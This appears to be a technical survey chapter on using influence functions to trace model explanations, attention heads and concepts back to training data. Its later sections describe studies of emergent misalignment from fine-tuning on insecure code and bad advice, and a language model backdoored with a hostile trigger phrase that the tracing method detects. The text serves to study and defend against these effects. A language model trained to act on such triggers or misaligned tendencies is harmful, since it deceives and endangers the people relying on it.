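The derivative of the first word's score is 0.012 with respect to its own parameter, θ₁, and −0.081 with respect to the second word's parameter, θ₂, so the score is nearly seven times as sensitive to θ₂. This happens because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes more confident, whichever word raises its confidence. Tracing the score will therefore tend to find training examples that changed the model's overall confidence.

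Retraining without A lowers the logit's saliency score by 18 per cent, from 1.10 to 0.90. The probability's saliency score falls by less than 5 per cent, because the model also becomes less confident, which raises the factor p(1 − p) and offsets most of the fall in θ₁. This factor is the same for every word in a sentence, so in a two-class model, choosing between the logit and the probability doesn't affect which word ranks first. The choice can greatly affect which training examples we then find, and the logit is safer.

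### The influence of a single training word

To find out which word of a training sentence mattered, Meng and colleagues replace the word with the "unknown word" token, a placeholder that language models use for words outside their vocabulary. Let z̃ be the altered sentence, with its original label. The influence of the word is the difference between the influences of the two sentences:

−vᵀ[∇L(z, θ*) − ∇L(z̃, θ*)]

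The vector v is the same as before, so each word requires only one extra gradient. A twenty-word sentence requires twenty, and in practice we would compute them only for the training sentences at the top of the list.

In the four-point example, we can represent a missing word with zero. Erasing the first word from A leaves the input (0, 0), where the loss gradient is zero because no parameter affects the output. The altered example therefore has no influence, so all of A's influence of 0.40 on θ₁ comes from the first word.

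The influences of the words in a real sentence may not add up to the influence of the whole sentence. Erasing either "not" or "good" from "not good" can change the loss a lot, and part of that effect comes from the two words together. The placeholder that replaces an erased word may also have acquired its own meaning during training. Meng and colleagues mention an all-zero word vector as an alternative.

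### What the experiments showed

Meng and colleagues first applied the method to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. They compared a TreeLSTM, a recurrent network that follows the grammatical structure of a sentence, with BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text.

For the test sentence "i loved it!", nearly all the top training sentences contained "love" or "loved". The confusing sentence about a love story was on the TreeLSTM's list but not on BERT's. Meng and colleagues think this explains why BERT performs better, but one sentence on one list is weak evidence for such a general claim.

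Another test sentence criticises a film before ending with "but i liked it". BERT's top training sentence for the word "liked" is about a film on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, which the reviewer found useless as an introduction to his theories but invaluable as a portrait. Both sentences follow criticism with praise, but the training sentence doesn't contain "liked", so a keyword search would have missed it. This is probably the most interesting result in the paper. Many of the other training sentences contain the salient word or a close synonym, and Meng and colleagues don't compare their method with a keyword search.

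The method also helped explain an error. One reviewer wrote that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" was to lower one's expectations. The classifier labeled this positive, and the most salient word for that label was "best". The method traced this explanation to training sentences that included "another best of the year selection" and a description of a film as the best in recent memory. The classifier had apparently learned to treat "best" as praise, even in the phrase "the best way", where the word is neutral. When Meng and colleagues traced the explanation for the correct label instead, they found training sentences with words such as "below", "lower" and "minimum".

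In two further experiments, Meng and colleagues changed the training data and retrained BERT. On IMDB film reviews, they altered one training example for each test example to reduce the saliency of the word the model should rely on. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.1%. On AG's News, a collection of news articles in four categories, it fell from 94.4% to 76.8%.

The falls are large, but the intervention was also large. IMDB has as many test reviews as training reviews, so altering one training example per test review could change much of the training set. The experiment had no control that altered the same number of randomly chosen examples, so it is hard to tell how much the influence scores contributed.

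In the other experiment, Meng and colleagues tried to repair errors. For each development example that the model misclassified, they added altered training examples intended to direct the model to the right word. Adding four per error raised test accuracy by about one point. Adding more than eight caused overfitting to the development set, and test accuracy dropped sharply. They compared these results with a model that received no extra data, so some of the gain may have come from having more examples.

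None of these experiments compares the predicted change in a saliency score with the actual change after retraining, so they don't test whether the method measures what it is supposed to. Accuracy is an indirect substitute, because altering a training example can flip a prediction without changing the saliency score by the predicted amount.

### Does the saliency score find the right word?

The saliency score is convenient because it is differentiable, but that doesn't ensure that it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what the model relied on. If the score picks the wrong word, even a perfect influence calculation will explain something that had little to do with the prediction.

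In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations are faithful by planting tokens whose importance they knew. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real training texts, and labeled the copies according to those tokens. Some of these shortcuts used one token, while others depended on two tokens appearing together or in a certain order. The resulting models reached almost 100% accuracy on test texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence of the label, and a faithful explanation should rank them first.

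The table gives precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. Each range covers three datasets with three kinds of shortcut. The LSTM is an ordinary recurrent network, related to the TreeLSTM but different from it.

| Explanation | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, average of the components | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
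| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The average of the components ranks words in the same order as Meng and colleagues' sum, since every word vector has the same number of components. On BERT, the average missed more than half of the planted tokens. This is strong evidence that the objection holds for BERT, a model that Meng and colleagues used.

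The sum does badly because it measures how S changes when every component of the word vector rises by the same small amount, and there is no particular reason to choose that direction. Positive and negative components also cancel. A word with the gradient (3, −3) scores 0 and a word with the gradient (0.5, 0.5) scores 1, although the output is six times as sensitive to the first word.

Other evidence on saliency is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that plain gradient maps are often noisy and fail to isolate the relevant features. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) used human judgements and found that integrated gradients performed best, while some saliency methods were not significantly better than random. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that these methods lack causal evidence that the highlighted text matters.

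### Using the norm instead of the sum

The best reply to the objection is that the problem comes from the sum, not the gradient. The L2 norm, ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared components, so components of opposite sign don't cancel. Bastings and colleagues found that this norm recovered at least 99% of the planted tokens on BERT in seven of the nine cases.

The norm is also just as easy to trace. Its derivative with respect to the parameters is

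∇‖g‖ = (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ g/‖g‖

which exists whenever g is not zero. In code, we can compute the direction u = g/‖g‖ once, treat it as a constant, and differentiate the single number uᵀg. This still takes only one inverse-Hessian-vector product, so for BERT there is no need to sacrifice faithfulness for convenience.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) further supports using gradients. The study tested explanation methods on three tasks, each with a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer. Its overall score combined several properties, including agreement with the words people marked as important and the drop in performance after masking the most salient words. A gradient-based method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of task and model.

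The L2 norm also often beat averaging, although the difference depended on the method. On a transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, averaging cut the score of gradient times input from 0.796 to 0.364, but cut the plain gradient's score only from 0.781 to 0.772. The study with planted tokens suggests that averaging harms the plain gradient much more than this.

The earlier finding about saliency maps and randomised parameters comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which also tested randomised training labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome depends on the data, and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. More encouragingly for text classifiers,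 *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that saliency maps were more sensitive to randomised parameters on text than on images.

A related test shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites Kindermans and colleagues (2019), who found that some saliency methods give different explanations after such a shift. The plain gradient stays the same because the adjusted network has the same slope at the shifted input as the original did at the original input, but gradient times input changes because the input has changed.

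The reply is less convincing for recurrent networks. On the LSTM, the norm found only about half of the planted tokens in most cases. LIME did better, and its coefficients are differentiable when its altered copies stay fixed, so it would be a reasonable choice there. The norm also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word supported the label or counted against it. Before tracing, one can plant a few shortcuts in a copy of the training data, train the model on it, and choose the explanation that finds them.

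### Methods that start from the prediction

Several methods trace a prediction, rather than an explanation of it, to parts of training examples. They usually set φ to the loss on a test example. They then divide each training example's influence among its words or pixels. This can show which part of a training image supported a prediction, but not why the model relied on a particular part of the test image.

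Koh and Liang derived the basic formula, which measures the effect of slightly changing a training input x:

−∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ*)

This formula also contains a mixed second derivative, but it is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the training input and the parameters, whereas Meng and colleagues' involves the test input. We can combine the two by replacing ∇L(z_test, θ*) with the gradient of a saliency score. The formula then estimates how each feature of a training example affected the model's reliance on a feature of the test example.

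Koh and Liang tried the formula on a problem whose cause they knew. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who weren't readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The formula for training inputs showed that the child marker contributed much of this influence.

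The formula can be wrong when the change to the input is large. In the four-point example, let φ = θ₁ and consider the first word of A, whose input is 1. The formula gives an influence of −1.80, and dividing by the number of examples, four, gives −0.45 as the rate at which θ₁ changes with the input. Raising the input slightly would lower θ₁, because a smaller parameter would then be enough to reach A's target. Erasing the word changes its input from 1 to 0, so at this rate θ₁ would rise from 1.10 to 1.55. After retraining, θ₁ instead falls to 0.90.

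Meng and colleagues' replacement method predicts 1.00, which is at least in the right direction. It compares the complete example with the erased one, while the input derivative describes only small changes. Koh and Liang give the same difference formula and recommend it for discrete data such as text, because it doesn't require a small change in the input.

### Finding artifacts in text

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses these ideas to look for artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in a dataset but not in the real task. The approach is called training-feature attribution. One version finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, takes the gradient of the influence with respect to each word, and counts which words rank highest most often.

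Some IMDB reviews include a numerical rating, and a classifier can use the number instead of reading the review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirmed this on 100 test reviews with ratings. Replacing each rating with the opposite extreme flipped 38% of the predictions. They then counted how often each method listed a rating among its top five words:

| Method | Reviews with a rating in the top five |
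|---|---|
| Gradient on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Relative influence with gradients on training words | 98% |
| Relative influence with a word-based classifier | 48% |
| Euclidean similarity with a word-based classifier | 99% |

Relative influence is a version of the influence function that favours training examples with a specific effect on the test case. The word-based classifier learns which words distinguish the most influential training texts from the least influential. Combining the two kinds of attribution can clearly help, but the result depends heavily on the combination. Similarity finds training texts that resemble the test text, whether or not removing them would change anything, so it does not measure influence.

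Training-side attribution has a clearer advantage when the artifact is a relation between words. Models that predict whether one sentence implies another often predict that it does merely because the sentences share words. In the HANS dataset, which tests for this error, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the test example can't reveal the pattern. In the training data, only some words appear in both sentences. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined similarity with integrated gradients, the top training word was one of these shared words in 80.9% of cases, compared with at most 39.5% with relative influence and 16.7% for random words.

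They also asked nine graduate students to identify artifacts planted in film reviews. The students' accuracy was 47.0% with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with integrated gradients on the test review, and 3.7% with influential training reviews alone. They took about two minutes longer with training-feature attribution than with either alternative. The group was small, but the students did much better when they saw the relevant words in the training reviews than when they saw only the whole reviews.

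The method needs test examples that already expose the artifact, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider its biggest limitation. To save time, they calculated influence using only the last layer of BERT. Bastings and colleagues say that Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient, and blame this for an accuracy of only 12–13% in finding a one-word shortcut planted in SST.

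### Finding influential regions in training images

Bacha and George adapted training-feature attribution to images. They begin with a two-dimensional ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector w. The correct rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All the training examples lie on the first axis except (0, c), which is the only one that contains information about the second feature.

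Let M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, where X is again the table of training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a test input x* is a sum with one term for each feature k of each training example i:

f(x*) = Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢ xᵢₖ (Mx*)ₖ

For x* = (0, t), the only nonzero term is the one for the second feature of the last example, and it equals the whole prediction, tc²/(c² + λ). The decomposition therefore attributes the prediction to the correct example and feature.

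An influence function would find the same example but greatly underestimate its effect, because the example has high leverage. With c = t = 1 and λ = 0.1, removing the last example and refitting lowers the prediction from 0.91 to 0, while the influence function estimates a fall of only 0.08.

Deep networks have no such exact decomposition. Bacha and George instead measure the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a training image and a test image, then differentiate this similarity with respect to the training pixels. A positive similarity means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The calculation does not use the Hessian. They also tried influence functions, but these tended to select outliers and images with high loss.

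To check the pixel maps, they trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images they chose the 20 most influential held-out images. They kept the top-scoring pixels of each image, replaced the others with the dataset's average colour, and trained the network on the result. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels:

| Share of pixels kept | Change in test loss, top pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
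|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |

The top pixels reduced the loss more at every level, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. The network took only one extra gradient step, which Bacha and George describe as retraining, and the images were not in its original training data. The test therefore shows that the highlighted pixels help when the network learns from a new image, but not that they shaped the trained model.

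Another experiment shows an advantage of starting from the prediction. Bacha and George added a red square to every training picture of a sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by the square. It then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one of these test images, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause of the error. The pixel maps for the influential training images highlighted the red square. A heat map of the test image couldn't have shown the cause, because the error came from the square's absence. A method that begins with the salient part of the test image has the same limitation.

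### Token scores in language models

A language model's loss on a training document is an average over its tokens, the words or word pieces that the model predicts one at a time, so the gradient divides into one part per token. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) gives each token the influence of its own term in the loss. This measures the token's influence as a prediction target but not as context for later tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead compares each training token's probability under two updated versions of the model.

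In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead divide the gradient by position in the text, so that the token scores add up to the document's score. They note that a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting it, because the activations at each position also carry information about earlier tokens. Meng and colleagues' replacement method comes closer to measuring that effect because it reruns the model on the whole altered sentence, but it needs a separate gradient for each word.

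To obtain a known answer, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts. The evidence for a fact lay in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document buried it. The usual training loss made this worse. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. Tokens that state a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing to the scores.

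In one difficult setting, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the correct documents. Removing the factor 1 − p from the gradient raised this to 35%, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. On a separate benchmark that involved retraining, removing the factor improved all the methods tested, in one case by 4.9 times. Meng and colleagues' classifiers use the same kind of loss, so their lists of training sentences may also omit those the model has learned well.

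*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) extends the approach to models that take both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to break a network's activations into many interpretable features, each active on only a few inputs. The method divides a training example's influence among these features, and then among the phrases and image regions where each feature is active. On a visual question-answering task, removing the 256 most influential features flipped 38.3% of one model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features.

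This is good evidence that the selected features matter to the model's answers, but it doesn't test whether the training examples had the estimated effect. Yao and colleagues say that researchers still rarely connect the evidence in a test image with the training examples behind it. Their calculation also starts from the loss on a test example, so it traces the model's answer rather than its reliance on a given region of the test image.

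## Replacing a discrete or fitted explanation with a smooth score

A discrete explanation, such as the name of the top-ranked word, has no useful derivative, so an influence function can't trace it directly. A common workaround is to replace the explanation with a differentiable score that tracks how close the explanation is to changing, then trace that score with the ordinary influence-function formula.

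### The gap between two scores

In the four-point example, the first word ranks first because θ₁ = 1.10 is larger than θ₂ = 1.05. The gap φ(θ) = θ₁ − θ₂ makes a good stand-in because it is positive exactly when the first word is on top. Its gradient is (1, −1), so an example's influence on the gap is its influence on θ₁ minus its influence on θ₂. The gap starts at 0.05:

| Example removed | Predicted gap | Gap after retraining | Top word after retraining |
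|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −0.15 | Second |
| B | 0.15 | 0.25 | First |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | First |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | First |

The influence function correctly predicts that the second word overtakes the first without A, but it again predicts only half the true change in the gap.

With slightly different targets, that error would have hidden a change of rank. If the targets of C and D were 0.95 instead of 1.05, the gap would start at 0.15. The influence function would then predict a gap of 0.05 without A, with the first word still on top, but retraining would give −0.05. Estimates that are too small miss some changes of rank, so any example whose predicted effect is a large fraction of the gap is worth checking, even if the predicted gap keeps its sign.

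With more than two features, any of the others might replace the top-ranked one. We can trace each feature's score separately, using one inverse-Hessian-vector product per feature, and subtract to get the influence on the gap between any two. For a top-three list, the gaps that matter are between the three listed features and those just below them.

*XAI-Refine* (2026), which is about training a model until its explanations meet set requirements, also uses differentiable substitutes for discrete rankings and repeated model fitting. These include pairwise ranking losses for orderings and hinge losses for the direction of an effect. However, a hinge loss is a poor choice for tracing because, unlike the gap, it has a flat region. Once the model meets the requirement by some margin, the loss and its derivative are both exactly zero.

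### Soft ranks

A feature's rank is one plus the number of features with higher scores. Each comparison is a step function, and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) shows a standard way to smooth such steps in a ranking metric. It replaces the step with a sigmoid, σ(Δs/τ), where Δs is the difference between two scores and the temperature τ controls the smoothness. The same substitution gives a soft rank for feature i:

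rankᵢ ≈ 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ((sⱼ − sᵢ)/τ)

A smaller temperature approximates the exact rank better, but it also makes the derivative less useful. In the four-point example, let p = σ((θ₁ − θ₂)/τ), a soft version of "the first word is on top". Values above 0.5 mean yes:

| Temperature τ | p at the start | Predicted p without A | p after retraining without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
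| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.93 | Below 0.001 |

At τ = 0.01 the sigmoid is nearly flat at the starting gap of 0.05, so the influence function wrongly predicts that the first word will stay ranked first. The temperature τ should be at least comparable to the gaps between the scores. Choosing τ involves the same trade-off as choosing β in the softplus function.

For a single pair of features, the sigmoid of the gap ranks the training examples in the same order as the plain gap. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, note that a strictly increasing transformation of a measurement leaves the exact ranking of the training examples unchanged. The ranking given by an influence function also stays the same, because the transformation multiplies every example's influence by the same positive number. The choice between the sigmoid and the plain gap starts to matter when a stand-in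 combines several comparisons.

Their experiment with a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. They computed exactly how a one-step update on each training example changed four measurements of the same prediction. The soft margin, which compares the correct class with all its rivals together, ranked the training examples exactly as the test loss did. The hard margin, which uses only the strongest rival, and the raw logit each gave a significantly different ranking. Because the calculation was exact, these differences came from the choice of stand-in rather than from approximation error.

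For a predicted class, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the log-odds of the correct class in most of its classification experiments, and notes that some measurements work better than others in practice. The log-odds are convenient because they don't flatten out as the model becomes confident. With more than two classes, however, they can be negative even when the class is still the one predicted, for instance at a probability of 0.4. The difference between the class's score and the highest score among the other classes changes sign exactly when the predicted class changes, but it has a kink wherever a different class becomes the highest-scoring alternative.

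### A stand-in for accuracy

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of grammar in language models, carries out the whole procedure, including a test of the original discrete quantity. The researchers wanted to know which training sentences lead a model to prefer "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". The usual score for such pairs is accuracy, which counts the pairs where the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy changes in steps, so it has no useful derivative.

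Dai and colleagues average the loss −log σ(m) over many sentence pairs, where the margin m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The gradient for one pair is −σ(−m)∇m, so each pair has weight σ(−m). This weight is 0.5 for a tied pair and less than 0.01 for a pair with a margin of 5. They chose this loss to concentrate on weak preferences, but it also gives a weight of more than 0.99 to a pair with a margin of −5, which is as far from a tie as a pair with a margin of 5. A soft accuracy, the average of σ(m), would give the most weight to near-ties and may be closer to the discrete question of which sentence the model prefers.

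They trained five small language models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and studied fifteen grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell more than when they removed random sentences with similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

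This result is strong evidence that the stand-in worked, because the final test measured accuracy directly, on sentence pairs not used in the tracing. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but removing another phenomenon's sentences lowered it by only 0.3. Accuracy measures what a model prefers rather than what it relied on, but the same approach applies to a discrete explanation.

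### Smoothing the training loss

Smoothing can also fix the step that traces a model back to its training examples. In an early case, Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), has a kink at s = 1, where s is the model's score for the correct label. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. The hinge is straight on both sides of the kink, so its second derivative does not indicate how close an example is to the kink.

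They kept the trained model and calculated influence with a smooth version of the loss:

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

This is the softplus function applied to 1 − s, with β = 1/t. They then removed each of the 100 most influential training examples, one at a time, retrained with the original hinge loss, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on one misclassified test image. The correlation was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1, and it fell further at larger values of t.

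A very small t worked here, although a very large β failed for the single ReLU unit earlier. This is probably because a trained support vector machine usually has some training examples exactly on the kink, where even a narrow smooth region covers them, while the ReLU unit's input was some distance from its kink.

The experiment shows that influence estimates can still be usable when a model is trained with a non-smooth loss. But it smooths only the hinge loss, so if the explanation is the top word, its derivative is still zero and we need a separate smooth substitute for it.

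### Tracing the origin of an attention head

Some explanations name a part of the network instead of a part of the input. Language models contain attention heads, units that collect information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed that earlier occurrence. "This is an induction head" is a yes-or-no statement, so it can't serve as φ.

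Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, handle this in three steps:

1. Use a metric to locate the head. For induction heads, it measures how much attention a head pays, in a repeated sequence, to the token after the previous copy of the current one.
2. Keep the chosen head fixed and consider only its parameters, θₕ.
3. Choose a differentiable probe function f that measures how well the head performs its job, and use it in place of the test loss.

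The influence of a training example z on the head is then

−∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₕ)

where both gradients and the Hessian cover only the head's parameters. (The calculation uses EK-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian that makes it practical for large models.) Nobody has to differentiate the choice of head, just as Meng and colleagues never had to differentiate their choice of word.

For an induction head, the probe function uses sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. At each position t with an earlier copy of the current token, let yₜ be the token that followed the copy. If rₜ is the head's output and u(y) is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token y, then rₜ · u(yₜ) is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy. The probe function sums this contribution over these positions and averages the sum over sequences. The tokens are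 random so that the measurement reflects copying in general and not familiarity with particular phrases. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, the probe function is the average attention on that token.

### Retraining to test the influence on heads

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four models from the Pythia family of small open language models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They focused on the part of training when each head forms. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 training samples and selected the top 100,000. They then trained the model again, either repeating the selected samples or masking their gradients so that the model could not learn from them.

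The reported share of removed or repeated samples is at most 10%, although the settings for one 160M run list 100,000 repeated samples out of 819,200 analysed, which is 12%. Removing the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX code and meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether the method merely finds repetition, which a simple search could do as well, Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched these samples in repeated word pairs and triples, entropy and subject area. The samples chosen by influence still had the strongest effect.

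The choice of smooth score also matters. In another comparison, the selected samples had less effect when the probe function was replaced with one that measured only where the head attends. The original function also measures whether the head passes on the token it finds there, which a head can fail to do even when it attends to the right place.

The retraining results are more convincing because Chen and colleagues scored the heads afterwards with a different metric from the probe function used for tracing. They also switched off the head in the smallest model and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell. This gave the same ordering of the retrained models.

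However, the influential samples mostly affected when the heads formed, not whether they formed. Models with added or removed samples eventually reached similar scores, and the induction head still developed to some extent when 95% of the samples were masked during part of its formation. So the method can identify data that speeds up a head's development, but it does not show that the head exists because of those particular samples.

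Chen and colleagues also traced heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples again contained repetition, though it was often looser, such as lists of similar phrases and tables of monthly figures. They did not retrain these models because of the cost, so they have no causal evidence at these sizes. The method uses only a head's own parameters, so it misses effects that reach the head through other parts of the network.

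### Tracing a concept

A user may also want to explain behaviour in terms of a concept, such as a hostile personality that a language model adopts in its answers. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction v in a network's activations. They can find it with a probe, a simple model fitted to the activations to detect the concept, or take it from a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a(x; θ) is the vector of activations at one layer for input x, the natural measurement is

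φ(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) replaces the test loss with this number. The number is differentiable because v stays fixed and only the activations depend on θ. An SAE feature's activation normally passes through a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest activations, which gives an inactive feature a zero derivative, so it's better to trace its value before that step.

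The full calculation is no cheaper than an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues simplify it in stages until only a dot product remains. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to θ, and let ∇ₐL(z) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L = J(z)ᵀ∇ₐL(z). The stages are:

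1. Concept Influence, with the Hessian: −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
2. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix: −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z).
3. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix too: −v · ∇ₐL(z).
4. Replace the gradient with a difference between activations: v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]. This is called the projection difference.
5. Leave out the model's own answer: v · a(training answer). This is called the vector filter.

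(The paper writes the first three stages without the minus sign. With the sign, a positive score has the same meaning throughout.)

The third stage speeds up scoring but removes J(x), the only term that depends on the test input x, so the score is the same for every test input. The fast methods can find training examples that promote a concept in general, but they can't explain why the concept was active for a particular input. The last stage also removes the comparison with what the model already does, so a training answer that resembles the model's usual answers may get a high score even though training on it would change little.

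Kowal and colleagues measured how long each method took to score 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The vector filter is about 20 times faster than the two methods that use a Hessian. The true difference is larger, because the times for those two methods exclude the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

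### Does tracing a concept find the right data?

The main experiments used emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on four datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the training examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the top examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were.

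Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could give the model a higher evil score than training on all of them. With insecure code, the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher than the full dataset's score of about 1 out of 100.

The simpler methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, where they beat ordinary influence functions. On the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not look evil, so its activations may not point in the evil direction even if training on it pushes the model that way.

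The results were different on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning the related model Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result of any method: fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. A dot product may be enough to filter out obviously toxic examples.

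In a smaller test with a known answer, a language model for children's stories learned to give hostile replies after a trigger phrase. Kowal and colleagues compared the model's features before and after this training to find new ones without using the trigger, then traced the new features to the training data. This tracing identified the examples with the trigger with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random selection.

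These experiments all test whether the method finds training data that changes behaviour or contains a planted pattern. None compares the predicted change in v · a with the actual change after retraining. They support using a concept as a target, but they don't show that the influence estimates are accurate.

### Explanations that have to be fitted

Concept Influence keeps the direction v fixed. When v comes from a probe, which is a simple model fitted to the network's activations, refitting the probe after the network changes may give a different direction. LIME's coefficients may also change, because they come from a fit to the network's outputs. We can therefore either keep the fit fixed and trace the value it gives, or refit as the network changes and trace the coefficients.

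A probe with one activation shows how freezing the fit and refitting can give different results. Suppose the activation is x = 2 and the probe should output y = 1. The fitted coefficient is w = 0.5, which gives a reading of wx = 1. Extra weight on some training example then raises the activation to 2.2. With the fit frozen, the reading rises to 1.10, and the example seems to have strengthened the concept. Refitting gives w ≈ 0.45 and returns the reading to 1, since the network represents the same concept, only on a larger scale.

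Freezing the fit makes sense if the probe is already in use, for example as a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold. Letting the fit change is better for finding out how training data affected the relation between the network's features and its behaviour.

### Differentiating through a ridge regression

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, let the fit move. They wanted to explain when a language model refuses a request, and fitted a ridge regression that predicts refusal from SAE features. Here X is a table of feature activations with one row for each evaluation prompt, and Y lists the model's tendency to refuse each prompt. The coefficients are

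W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

To find how W changes, it is easiest to write the solution as UW = XᵀY and apply a small change to both sides. Keeping only first-order terms gives

ΔU·W + U·ΔW = ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY

with ΔU = ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX. Solving for ΔW,

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY − ΔU·W) + U⁻¹XᵀΔY

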